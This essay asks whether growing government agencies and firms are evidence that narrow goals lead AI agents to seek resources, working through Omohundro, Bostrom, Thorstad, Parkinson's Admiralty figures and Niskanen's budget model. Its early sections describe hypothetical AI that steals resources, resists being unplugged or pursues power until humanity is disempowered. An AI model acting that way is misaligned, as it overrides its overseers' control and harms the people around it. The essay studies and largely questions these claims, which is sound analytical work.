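# Do growing bureaucracies and firms show that narrow goals lead to resource-seeking? Budget maximization, mission creep and AI agents

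## The claim about AI and the organizations used to test it

Government agencies often end up with more people, money and tasks than their founders planned for. The Treasury set up the United States Secret Service in 1865, for example, to catch counterfeiters when much of the paper money in circulation was fake. After an assassin killed President McKinley in 1901, Congress asked the Service to guard presidents as well, and the next year two of its men began doing so full time. Later laws had it protect former presidents and presidential candidates and investigate credit-card fraud. The Service is no longer part of the Treasury, most people now know it for its bodyguards, and it has around 8,000 employees and a budget of roughly $3 billion a year.

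Some researchers predict that AI agents, meaning AI systems that make plans and carry them out, would try to gather resources whatever their goal, because money, computing power and freedom of action help with nearly everything. Growth alone can't show whether an agency that started with a narrow mission did the same thing, though histories like this one are used in the debate over AI because they can look like early instances of it in a system made of people. The Secret Service grew in large part because Congress kept giving it work, whereas the predicted AI agent would seek resources without being asked.

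### Why resources would help with almost any goal

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a means for what it leads to, as a student might sit through a course to get the certificate. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that agents could have very different final goals and still pursue the same few means.

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) made an early case for this claim in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives". Omohundro defined these as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and they include protecting themselves, keeping their goals unaltered, and acquiring resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot, arguing that without very careful design even this seemingly harmless machine would steal resources and resist being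 unplugged.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains why a chess robot would seek resources. The robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it forms the subgoals of getting both. Since its goal gives weight only to chess, it has no reason not to break into other people's computers or rob a bank.

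Let V(r) be the value, by an agent's own standards, of the best outcome it can expect to reach with resources r. An agent that holds an extra amount d can always leave it unused, so V(r + d) is never lower than V(r). That much is hard to dispute. It is riskier to conclude that the agent will seek d, because getting it usually has drawbacks. These include time and effort, the chance that others will retaliate, and damage to anything else the agent cares about. The agent has reason to seek d only if V(r + d) − V(r) is greater than the drawbacks, measured in the same units. The last drawback doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot, which cares about nothing beyond its goal.

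Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the convergence thesis the wording that most later writers quote. It says that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of realizing its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If both theses are right, we can't assume that a very intelligent machine would have decent aims, but we can predict something about its conduct even without knowing them.

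Bostrom also doubts that "drive" is a good word for this. Most people have reason to file a tax return, because it avoids trouble that would interfere with much else they want, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to file tax returns. Likewise, an agency can have a good reason to ask for money without any inner push to grow.

Even a goal with a fixed end point could lead an agent to keep acquiring resources, provided that acquiring them has almost no downside. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as extra resources had no relevant downside and it had nothing better to do. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with mature space technology and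 no rivals would be in this position. He allows that investing in more resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that can't expand so easily or that have competitors of similar power.

Every organization belongs to that less favored group. An agency that wants another $100 million, for example, has to get it from people who have other uses for it.

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom bases the argument on organizations. The abstract of Omohundro's paper mentions only AI systems, and the closest his 2008 talk comes is a remark about "collective agents" made of many components. In a later blog post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says that the drives apply to anything that is trying to accomplish something, and lists committees and companies alongside insect hives and bacteria, but he gives no case of a company that behaved this way. Bostrom's comparisons are with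 individual people. The one political body he discusses is a hypothetical world government, which he uses in a footnote as an example of restraint because it might decline to develop a technology that could help rebels. The argument about AI therefore doesn't depend on the history of agencies and firms. If every agency in the world turned out to have grown for reasons unconnected with its mission, the argument would lose a supporting example, but the reasoning about the chess robot would be as good or bad as before.

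### Three claims of rising strength

Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to do from what would help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims and adds a third, stronger one, which the more alarming predictions about AI depend on.

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
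- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does like to be paid every month, so a mild form of Goal Pursuit can be true of a person even when the catastrophic version is plainly false of them. In the terms used above, Goal Realization is the claim that V rises with r for a wide range of goals and situations, which is stronger than the claim that V never falls. The other two claims also depend on the costs, which depend on everything else the agent values.

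He concludes that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the claim could still be true.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025), also a philosopher, defends part of what Thorstad attacks. He represents complete ignorance about an agent's final goals by treating them as randomly drawn, then asks whether an agent that chooses whatever best serves those goals would more likely than not choose power. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea, but proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing something about its goals. He argues that the thesis predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

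Agencies often run into that limit. Suppose a legislature offers an agency either a larger budget with an inspector in every office or a smaller budget with freedom to act as it chooses. An agency that mainly needs equipment would see the first option as giving it more power, while one that mainly needs to act fast and quietly would see the second that way. "Organizations seek resources" is therefore a looser prediction than it sounds, and an agency that turns down money doesn't necessarily refute it.

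The evidence from organizations bears mostly on Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization hardly needs testing, since nobody doubts that an agency can do more with more resources. No agency or firm has come near to disempowering humanity, as the catastrophic version of the claim describes. The closest precedent is probably the military coup, in which an army seizes the government that pays it. Coups do sometimes happen, but they are local, and other people eventually undo many of them.

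### Who it is that wants more

The AI agent in these arguments is a single entity with one set of goals. An organization has at least three parts. The first is its stated mission, written in a statute, a charter or a line in an annual report. The second is the officials who run an agency or the managers who run a firm, who have careers, incomes and convictions of their own. The third is whoever pays and gives instructions. For an agency this is the sponsor, usually a legislature or a ministry, and for a firm it is the owners.

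"The Secret Service wants a bigger budget" could mean three things. The mission may require it, because Congress has put a long list of people under protection and each of them needs guards around the clock. The officials may want it for their own reasons, since a larger service has more senior posts and no director wants to be short of staff on the day of a shooting. The economist William Niskanen built his model of the budget-maximizing agency on interests of this kind. Or the sponsor, Congress, may want more done. After Robert Kennedy was killed during the 1968 presidential campaign, Congress decided that major candidates should have protection, and it would have had to pay whichever agency provided it.

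Sponsors also restrict agencies. In 1908 Congress stopped the Justice Department from borrowing Secret Service detectives, and the department hired its own investigators, who became the core of what is now the FBI. A chart of the Secret Service's budget wouldn't show whose wishes caused the change in a given year.

Of these readings, only the one about the mission resembles the chess robot, which has a narrow final goal and seeks resources as a means to it. In the reading about officials, people also seek resources as a means, but their final goals are salary, security or reputation, and the mission is at most an argument they make to the sponsor. Evidence for that reading would confirm that people with ordinary goals like to control money, but it wouldn't show what a narrow goal leads to by itself.

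Omohundro's 2008 talk gives a reason for caution about treating an organization as a single agent. He observes that a collective agent often behaves irrationally as a whole because two or more of its parts are each behaving rationally. Competition can correct this, since rivals profit from one's mistakes, but on his account it corrects only the mistakes that some rival is currently exploiting. A firm in a crowded market faces that pressure every day. Many agencies have no competitor for their main task, so they can go on for decades serving their officials, their sponsor and their mission in shifting proportions.

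### The inference in four steps

The argument that runs from organizations to AI comes down to this:

1. The organization has a narrow goal.
2. It accumulates resources.
3. It accumulates them because they serve that goal.
4. The same reason would move an AI agent.

Some writers use the comparison to support the prediction about AI, treating growing agencies and firms as goal-seeking systems that already tend to seek resources. Others use it against the prediction. The researcher Katja Grace, for example, points out that corporations have goals and great abilities but have not taken over the world.

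In 1865, the Secret Service had the narrow goal of catching counterfeiters. The law has since given it several other duties, and some of its growth may simply be the cost of those duties. Comparing today's budget with the 1865 mission could therefore overstate how far the agency's resources have outgrown its goal. The comparison should also account for the large increases in prices and population since 1865.

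The argument depends mostly on the word "because" in step 3. A budget can grow because the mission needs money, because officials enjoy spending it, or because a sponsor keeps adding tasks. The same difficulty arises with individuals. People gather far more than they need to live on, and Bostrom attributes much of this to status, mates, friends and influence. Those motives are very different from calculating what one narrow goal requires. Supporting step 3 requires evidence that the people in charge sought the resources, that they did so for the sake of the mission, and ideally that they stopped asking when the mission had no use for more.

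Even if an agency passes all of these tests, step 4 still requires the AI agent to be in a similar position. Its goal must really be narrow, and it must gain more from acquiring resources than it loses by acquiring them. An instruction to an AI agent may be as poor a guide to its goals as a statute is to an agency's. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model that was already far from the best when he wrote, to suppose it were superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumors to speed up the research. Its reply rejected the idea on the ground that the purpose was to save lives and end suffering. A reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do with real tools and a real budget, but it does make it harder to assume that an AI agent given a one-line task has no goals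 beyond that task.

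## Measuring an organization's growth and removing the ordinary causes

The second step in the argument from organizations to AI is that an organization accumulates resources. A rising budget isn't enough to establish this, because spending also rises when prices go up, when more people need the service, or when an employer has to match pay elsewhere. Those things would raise an agency's spending even if its officials had no wish to expand. We therefore need to measure the growth, subtract what such causes account for, and see how much is left.

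### Budget, staff and jurisdiction

Budget figures are easy to find, but comparing them across years requires adjusting for inflation, and the result depends on the price index used. Adjusting by consumer prices shows what taxpayers gave up. An index of what government buys, which is largely labor, tends to rise faster, so it makes the same agency appear to have grown less. Budgets also combine the money an agency spends on its own operations with the money it passes on. A pension office may spend twice as much because twice as many people have retired, without employing any more clerks.

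Counting employees avoids the price problem but misses everyone who works for an agency without being on its payroll. Light found in *The True Size of Government* that the number of US federal employees had hardly changed since 1984, and that when the wider workforce grew, the growth came largely from contractors and people paid through grants. There were 3.4 of these workers for every federal employee in 2010 and 2.6 in 2015, so a payroll count would have missed a large fall as well as the earlier rises. Brookings' *The true size of government* puts the whole workforce, including soldiers and postal workers, at about 10 million when President Obama took office, 11.3 million after his economic stimulus, and about 9 million near the end of his term. These totals are rough because Light had to estimate how many full-time jobs each contract or grant supported, including jobs at suppliers. Nobody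 has a precise count, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Impact on Labor Market of Potential Reductions in Federal Employment* (2025).

Jurisdiction, meaning an agency's legal powers and tasks, has no natural unit. Counting statutes or types of case gives a power that nobody uses the same weight as one in daily use. The Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits on American defense contracts, had only a few hundred employees in its last years. *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability* (Libgober, 2020) reports that by the early 1970s the Board's backlog of unexamined sales had reached $152 billion while its staff shrank every year. The Board was enormous if measured by what it was entitled to examine, but small and shrinking if measured by its staff.

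### Parkinson's Admiralty

The most famous figures on bureaucratic growth come from the Admiralty, the department that ran Britain's navy. Parkinson (1955), a naval historian writing in *The Economist*, reported that its officials increased by 78 percent, from 2,000 in 1914 to 3,569 in 1928, while the navy lost a third of its men and two-thirds of its ships. He gave the growth as 5.6 percent a year, which is the total increase divided by fourteen, but the compound rate is about 4.2 percent.

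People now use "Parkinson's law" for the essay's opening remark that work expands to fill the time available. The law Parkinson proposed in the essay is that staff numbers rise at much the same rate whether the work increases, shrinks or disappears. His explanation begins with an official, A, who feels overworked. A could resign, share the job with a colleague, or ask for two subordinates. He would lose his pension if he resigned, and a colleague would be a rival for promotion, so he asks for subordinates. He needs two because a single assistant would be almost his equal and his only possible successor. When one of them also complains of overwork, A gets two assistants for each. Seven people now do what one did, and all seven are busy because they pass drafts to one another, with A staying late to correct a letter until it reads exactly as he would have written it alone.

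If Parkinson was right, Admiralty officials wanted more staff for status and safety from rivals, not for the sake of the navy. The Admiralty's growth would then count against the claim that organizations gather resources because their missions require them.

The essay is partly a joke. It ends with a formula in which a department needs fewer new staff the more units it has to administer, and with a prediction that growth will "invariably" fall between 5.17 and 6.56 percent a year. When a member of Parliament asked the Chancellor about the law that December, he replied that the non-industrial civil service had fallen by some 50,000 since October 1951, according to Hansard (1955), the official record of debates.

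The Admiralty numbers were serious, though, and the figures the department gave Parliament in Hansard (1926) show how much its apparent growth depends on the measure. Headquarters staff rose 59 percent, from 2,072 in July 1914 to 3,289 in January 1926. The monthly cost of that staff, including a bonus on top of ordinary pay, rose 148 percent, from £42,863 to £106,194. British living costs had risen by about three-quarters, so the real increase in cost was around 40 percent.

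The ship count is a bigger problem. Parkinson's two-thirds drop covers only capital ships, the largest warships, according to American Heritage's retelling of his figures. The navy's full list of effective ships fell only from 545 to 468, or 14 percent. Neither figure measures the work that officials had to do. Parkinson expected readers to object that aircraft and submarines had made the navy more technical. He answered that the technical staff were in the dockyards, where the number of officials rose by only 40 percent. This helps his case, but it assumes that headquarters had no technical work of its own. In Hansard (1968), a defense minister defending his own payroll against a similar comparison replied that modern ships were far more complex and that most of the navy's civilian support staff worked in research, design, production and maintenance.

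Parkinson's comparison of 1914 with 1928 also uses only two dates, one on each side of a world war, so it can't distinguish steady growth from a wartime jump that never fully reversed. The later Admiralty totals he mentions, 8,118 staff in 1935 and 33,788 in 1954, have another world war between them. His 1928 total does suggest some peacetime growth when compared with the 1926 figure, if both sources counted the same people. None of these figures shows what officials asked for or why.

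### Rising demand

Wagner's law, named after the nineteenth-century German economist Adolph Wagner, holds that public spending grows as a country gets richer. In its stronger form, spending grows faster than income, because richer people want proportionally more schooling, roads and insurance. If that is right, rising incomes can explain a good deal of government growth without reference to how agencies behave.

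Thomas Borcherding tried to work out how much. He related the growth of government to income, wealth and population, and concluded in 1977 that rising public demand could account for only about half of it, as Kiewiet (1991) recounts in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*. The method starts from elasticities, which give the percentage change in spending that goes with a 1 percent change in something else. Researchers estimate these by comparing places at one time, then use them to predict growth over the years. In a version that Gramlich worked out in *Excessive Government Spending in the U.S.*, the equation for government purchases other than defense is

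growth in real purchases = 0.65 × growth in total income − 0.51 × growth in the relative price of public services + 0.35 × growth in population.

If income grows by 3 percent a year, and the relative price and population each grow by 1 percent, purchases should grow by about 1.8 percent a year. Borcherding's unexplained half is the actual growth above such a prediction.

Officials did not necessarily drive that half of the growth. Gramlich points out that spending may have been too low at the start, or that voters' tastes may have changed. The prediction is also modest, since it assumes that purchases grow more slowly than income. In the 1970s, American non-defense purchases exceeded the prediction even though their share of national output declined slightly.

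The size of the unexplained part depends heavily on the income elasticity. Ferris (2003), in *Do alternative measures of government result in alternative explanations for government size*, studied twenty countries from 1970 to 1997 and found an elasticity of roughly 0.4 in the short run but between 1.2 and 1.5 in the long run. If income grows 3 percent a year, it accounts for 1.2 points of yearly government growth at the short-run elasticity and 4.2 points at a long-run elasticity of 1.4. Ferris concludes that equations like Borcherding's generally understate the role of income. But Cevik and Dominguez (2026), in *Wagner in the Balkans*, found no evidence that rising income systematically expanded government spending in Europe between 1990 and 2024.

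"About half" is therefore a rough estimate from one method. Tullock wrote in *Government Spending* that economists "do not really know why" governments have grown in recent decades. He also pointed to a long level period from 1790 to 1929, which is hard to reconcile with any law, including Parkinson's, under which growth never stops.

These studies all concern government as a whole. For a single agency, the nearest equivalent of demand is usually its caseload.

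### Rising labor costs

A caseworker today can interview about as many families in a day as one could fifty years ago, while a factory worker produces far more. Factory wages rise with output, and the agency has to raise pay to keep its staff, so each interview costs more even though nothing about it has changed. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

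In Gramlich's calculation, the relative price of public services grows at labor's share of costs times real wage growth, minus productivity growth. With a labor share of 0.7, real wages rising 1.8 percent a year and no productivity growth, the relative price rises about 1.3 percent a year. A book review from the Independent Institute gives a lower figure of almost 1 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent over a decade. According to the review, Wagner's and Baumol's effects together explain less than half of the rise in public spending.

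There are two reasons not to subtract all of this automatically. First, American statisticians assumed that government employees never become more productive, but federal personnel offices found gains of 1 to 2 percent a year in agencies that employed most federal civilians. Gramlich notes that gains of that size across all levels of government would be enough to cancel the entire rise in relative price. Second, the sponsor may respond to higher costs by buying less. At the price elasticity of −0.51 in the equation above, a 10 percent rise in cost would raise total spending by only about 5 percent.

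### Money that expires

Most US agencies must spend their discretionary budgets before the fiscal year ends or return what is left to the Treasury. Chicago Booth Review (2013) explains that they also have reason to fear that Congress will take leftover money as a sign that the budget was too large and cut the next one. An agency that spends everything it has left each September can look greedy when it is only responding to this rule.

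Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal agencies spend 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week before it. NBER's *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules*, a summary of the study's 2013 version, reports that 8.7 percent of spending on 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009 fell in the final week, compared with 1.9 percent if spending were even. To see whether the late money was well spent, the economists examined 686 large information technology projects, worth $130 billion, that the agencies' chief information officers had rated for quality. Projects from the last week were between two and six times as likely to have a lower rating.

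Since 1992, the Justice Department has been able to carry over some unspent money for information technology. It spent 3.4 percent of the year's total in that category in the last week, compared with 9.3 percent for everything else it bought. Because this difference appears within a single department, the rule that unspent money expires probably causes a good part of the surge. The evidence that carrying money over protects quality is much weaker, since Justice had only one last-week technology project, which received a top rating.

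The rule that unspent money expires explains waste better than growth. The money an agency rushes to spend at the end of the fiscal year was already in its budget, and if the rule applied throughout the period under study, it inflates spending in the first year as well as the last. The rule probably affects growth mainly by preventing cuts, since an agency that has spent everything gives its sponsor no sign that it could manage with less.

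### A worked example

Suppose an agency's spending rises from 100 to 260. Over the same period, general prices rise by 50 percent, its caseload rises by 30 percent, and labor costs raise the cost of each case by 10 percent beyond general inflation. Together, these changes would multiply spending by 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.1, or about 2.15.

| Cause taken into account | Spending explained | Actual spending above that |
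|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 160% |
| Prices up by half | 100 × 1.5 = 150 | 73% |
| Caseload up 30% | 150 × 1.3 = 195 | 33% |
| Labor costs up a further 10% | 195 × 1.1 = 214.5 | 21% |

An agency whose spending seemed to have grown by 160 percent is about a third larger than expected from prices and caseload, and about a fifth larger than expected when labor costs are also included. The unexplained amount after all three adjustments, 45.5, is also 28 percent of the increase in spending, so anyone who reports it as a percentage should say what it is a percentage of.

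Each line of the table depends on an assumption. A price index for government purchases already accounts for rising labor costs, so if the first step used one, those costs shouldn't be subtracted again. The caseload line assumes that 30 percent more cases cost 30 percent more, but some costs, such as headquarters, don't rise with each case. If only half of the agency's costs depend on the number of cases, the final remainder rises from 21 to 37 percent. Caseload also isn't always an outside cause. An agency can create cases for itself by advertising for applicants or reading its rules generously, and subtracting those cases would hide the behavior in question.

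The remaining fifth could come from a better service, a new duty from the legislature, waste, or officials who wanted a larger agency. We can't tell which from arithmetic alone, so we also need evidence about what officials say they want and what they do when someone offers them more.

### The agencies that closed

Histories of bureaucratic growth mostly cover agencies that still exist. The resulting distortion depends on how many agencies have closed, and the two best-known American counts differ widely.

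Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973, so only about 15 percent had gone. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) counted the agencies he could find from 1946 to 1997 and found that 251 of the 426 had ended by 1997. The article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent.

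Kaufman and Lewis studied different agencies. Kaufman compared two dates, so he would have missed an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950. He also looked only inside the executive departments, and Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) note in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that he admitted his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity". Lewis's agencies were all new, and some were temporary by design. Young agencies are more likely to close. Boin and colleagues found that about half of 63 federal bodies from the early New Deal lasted no more than twelve years, though 16 still existed in 2007. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) suggest that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is any good, so the risk of closure first rises and later falls.

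Kaufman and Lewis also disagreed about what counts as an agency's death. Kaufman counted an agency as dead only when the boundary around its group of people disappeared, whereas Lewis also counted one that had changed both its name and its function, as Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues explain in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations*. In 1995 Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and set up the Surface Transportation Board to take over its remaining work. Lewis treats that as a termination, though much of the old agency carried on under another name.

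A question about resources depends more on what happened to the people and the money. Libgober used federal personnel records from 1974 to 2016 to follow employees whose agencies Congress had closed after a perceived failure, and found that most kept working for the government at about the same pay. The Renegotiation Board was a rare exception. An agency can also lose people and money without Congress abolishing it. Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure* describes how this happened in 2025 to AmeriCorps, a community service agency, when officials from the Department of Government Efficiency put almost all its staff on leave and ordered an end to almost half of its grants.

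Survival is also a poor measure of how hard an agency works to preserve itself, because it depends partly on who wins elections. In Lewis's data, an agency's risk of termination was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began.

Closures can distort a record of growth even when other agencies take over the closed agencies' work and money. For example, ten agencies might each start with a budget of 100. Five rise to 150 and five fall to 50, and the legislature then closes the five small ones and gives each one's work and money to a different survivor. Every remaining agency has doubled its budget to 200, but the government still spends 1,000 in total. Someone who studied only the survivors would find that all of them had grown, although part of that growth would come from selection, in which small agencies close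 and large ones absorb their work and money.

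## Working through the model of the budget-maximizing agency

When an agency's spending rises by more than prices, caseload and labor costs can explain, its officials may have wanted it to be bigger. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, William Niskanen (1968) modeled this possibility with a set of equations. He assumed that officials seek the largest budget their sponsor would grant, then worked out how much their agency would produce and what it would cost. The numbers are small enough to check by hand, so we can see which conclusions depend on what officials want and which depend on how easily the sponsor gives in.

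### Why officials would want a large budget

Niskanen treated the budget as a means to other things officials might want: salary, the perquisites of office, public reputation, power, patronage, an agency that is easy to manage, and the ability to make changes. All of these, he contended, are "a positive monotonic function of the total budget of the bureau", meaning that each rises whenever the budget does. An official who cared little about pay but wanted to change things for the public good would therefore also seek a larger budget. He added that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets.

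This claim has the same form as instrumental convergence, since people with different final goals all pursue the same means. But these are the officials' goals, and they don't include the agency's mission. The same equations would describe an agency that guards presidents and one that prints tax forms, and the mission would matter only by affecting how much the sponsor is willing to pay for it.

Niskanen's 1971 book made the claim more carefully. According to Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, the book held that an agency is easier to manage and changes are easier to make when its budget is growing, whatever the budget's size. This is more believable, because the head of a huge department may well have a harder job than the head of a small office, but either will have an easier year if there is new money to settle quarrels with. It also changes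 the motive, since an official who wants an easy life would need the budget to keep rising.

### The all-or-nothing offer

Suppose the agency inspects bridges and Q is the number of inspections. The sponsor cares most about the busiest and oldest bridges, so each further inspection is worth a little less to it than the one before. Niskanen writes this marginal value as

V = a − bQ.

Adding up the value of every inspection from the first to the last gives the most that the sponsor would pay for the whole lot:

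B = aQ − bQ²/2.

The lowest total cost of doing the work is

TC = cQ + dQ²,

so the average inspection costs c + dQ, which rises with the number of inspections, perhaps because good inspectors are scarce. In Niskanen's example a = 200, b = 1, c = 75 and d = 0.25. If we read these as dollars, the first inspection is worth about $200 to the sponsor and each later one is worth $1 less.

A competitive industry selling inspections at a single price would expand until that price just covered the average cost. Setting the price, 200 − Q, equal to the average cost, 75 + 0.25Q, gives 100 inspections at $100 each. Buyers would pay $10,000 for inspections worth $15,000 to them.

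The agency's officials offer the sponsor a fixed number of inspections for a fixed budget, rather than selling inspections one at a time, and the sponsor can only accept or reject the offer. In the model the sponsor doesn't know what inspections cost and has nobody else to buy them from, so it accepts any package worth at least its price. Officials can therefore ask for the full value B. The $5,000 that buyers would have gained from a competitive industry can now pay for more inspections.

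B keeps rising until Q = a/b, which is 200, where one more inspection would be worth nothing. The budget would then be $20,000. But 200 inspections cost at least $25,000, so officials who promised them couldn't deliver. The best they can do is stop where the budget just covers the cost:

aQ − bQ²/2 = cQ + dQ², so Q = 2(a − c)/(b + 2d) = 250/1.5 ≈ 166.7.

The agency carries out two-thirds more inspections than the competitive industry, on a budget of $19,444. Niskanen calls this the budget-constrained case. Every dollar goes into inspections at the lowest possible cost, so an auditor would find no waste, but the agency carries out too many of them. The last inspection adds about $158 to the agency's costs and is worth about $33 to the sponsor. Overall, the sponsor is no better off than if the agency didn't exist.

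Suppliers gain if costs rise because the agency has to bid for scarce inspectors. The inspectors then collect $3,472 more than the least they would have worked for, compared with $1,250 under competition. Niskanen expected such suppliers to help officials campaign for the agency.

### When the sponsor would pay more than the work costs

If the sponsor values inspections much more highly, with a = 400, the most valuable package contains a/b = 400 inspections, and the sponsor would pay $80,000 for it. The lowest cost of delivering it is $70,000, which leaves officials $10,000 to spare. Offering more inspections would shrink the budget, because the additional ones would have negative value to the sponsor. This demand-constrained case begins where a reaches 2bc/(b − 2d), which is 300 with these costs.

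Niskanen calls the extra $10,000 "fat" and points out that officials in this position have no incentive to find out their lowest cost, let alone reveal it. Officials in the budget-constrained case do have that incentive. With a at 200, reducing c from 75 to 50 would let the agency carry out 200 inspections on $20,000. Further savings would change neither figure and would become fat. He therefore expected new agencies and those facing rising costs to be careful with money, and older agencies and those facing a sudden rise in demand not to be.

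Officials in both cases gain by promoting their service. If they persuade the sponsor that every inspection is worth a dollar more, the budget rises by about $212 when a is 200 and by about $400 when a is 400.

None of this makes an agency grow year after year. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, observes that the model is a theory of the level of spending and bears on growth only if officials have become more powerful over time. Dollery and Hamburger nevertheless take it to predict steady growth in every agency. Conybeare's reading fits the 1968 equations better, since output and budget do not change until the sponsor's valuation or the agency's costs do. When the valuation rises, the agency expands faster than a competitive industry would. Each one-dollar increase in *a* adds 1.33 inspections in the budget-constrained case, compared with 0.8 under competition.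 So the model could explain why an agency overreacts to rising demand, but the rise in demand has to come from outside the model.

### Budget or surplus

The economist David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, asks the reader to choose between two jobs. Abe has a budget of $10 million but has to spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and the rent. Bernie has a budget of $1 million and doesn't have to do anything. Most people would rather be Bernie, despite his smaller budget. Friedman concludes that officials would maximize the discretionary surplus, the difference between the budget and the lowest cost of the output they have promised.

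Friedman wondered whether anyone had suggested this before. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had done so in 1974, three years after Niskanen's book came out.

To see how much depends on the change, keep the sponsor, the costs and the all-or-nothing offer exactly as they were in the first example. Officials now want B − TC to be as large as possible. They add inspections only while the next one brings in more than it costs, so they stop where marginal value equals marginal cost:

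a − bQ = c + 2dQ, so Q = (a − c)/(b + 2d) = 125/1.5 ≈ 83.3.

That is exactly half of what the budget-maximizing agency produced. Officials could have offered any of these packages:

| Inspections | Budget | Lowest cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $8,750 | $4,375 | $4,375 |
| 83.3 | $13,194 | $7,986 | $5,208 |
| 100 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 150 | $18,750 | $16,875 | $1,875 |
| 166.7 | $19,444 | $19,444 | $0 |

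The sponsor would accept any row. An official who wants the biggest budget picks the last one, and an official who wants money to use freely picks the second. Increasing inspections from 150 to 166.7 adds $694 to the budget but reduces surplus by $1,875, so only someone who valued size itself, or the inspections themselves, would do it.

Both officials are self-interested and both can dictate terms to the sponsor, yet their agencies are very different. The first agency is too big but perfectly efficient. The second does fewer inspections than a competitive industry would. Its budget is a third smaller than the first agency's, and about 39 percent of the second agency's budget isn't needed for the work. We can therefore predict very little from officials' self-interest until we know what they are assumed to maximize.

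The same problem affects the phrase "seeks resources". The basic argument that more resources can't make an agent worse off assumes that the agent could leave the extra unused. Abe can't leave his $9.9 million unused, because it comes with an obligation to buy paper. Omohundro's chess robot would have no use for a computer that it had to use to run somebody else's payroll. An agency's published budget mixes money it can use for its own purposes with money it is obliged to spend on something else, and the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy built a rival model on the difference between what an agency spends on itself and what it passes on.

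Wyckoff (1990), in *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, points out that budget and surplus are only "intermediate goods", which officials use to get salary, perquisites and power. He argues that as a society gets richer, the choice between them shifts toward surplus. Surplus is a small part of the budget, so a sponsor will accept a given percentage increase in it more readily than the same percentage increase in the whole budget. He says it is much easier to give the Joint Chiefs of Staff a 10 percent raise than to add 10 percent to the Pentagon's budget. The bridge agency shows a similar pattern: when *a* doubles from 200 to 400, the largest budget that officials can get rises about fourfold, but the largest surplus rises almost sevenfold, from $5,208 to $35,208.

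Cullis and Jones had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, as Wyckoff also describes, by assuming that officials maximize the budget. Rising labor costs would then reduce waste. In the second example, an increase in c from 75 to 100 uses up the whole $10,000 of fat while the budget stays at $80,000. One theory thus predicts that agencies will become steadily more wasteful and the other that they will become efficient, and neither paper tested these predictions by measuring waste in an actual agency.

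### A sponsor that bargains

The sponsor in the 1968 model knows what inspections are worth to it, yet accepts a deal that leaves it with no net benefit. Conybeare argues that the prediction of too much output depends on the sponsor accepting such a deal. He describes a simple way to resist, taken from the economist Earl Thompson, an early reviewer of Niskanen's book. The sponsor pays a flat price per unit, equal to what the last unit offered is worth to it. If officials offer 166.7 inspections, the last one is worth $33.33, so the sponsor would pay that much for each, or $5,556 altogether. The work would cost $19,444, so officials have to offer less or close down.

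Officials who foresee this reply will offer 100 inspections, the same number the competitive industry would have carried out. The sponsor then pays $100 for each, and the $10,000 total just covers the cost. With a at 400, the officials would choose 200 inspections at $200 each, because offering more would lower the price of every inspection. The competitive industry would have carried out 260. A budget-maximizing agency can therefore produce too little, even though its officials want what Niskanen assumed they want.

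Conybeare also pointed out that Niskanen inconsistently let the agency make all-or-nothing offers but had a private monopolist sell at a single price, which is why his monopolist produces only 50. A monopolist that could make the same offers would choose 83.3 and earn $5,208, the same as the agency whose officials maximize surplus. Much of the contrast between agencies and firms in the 1968 paper therefore comes from giving the agency a stronger bargaining position.

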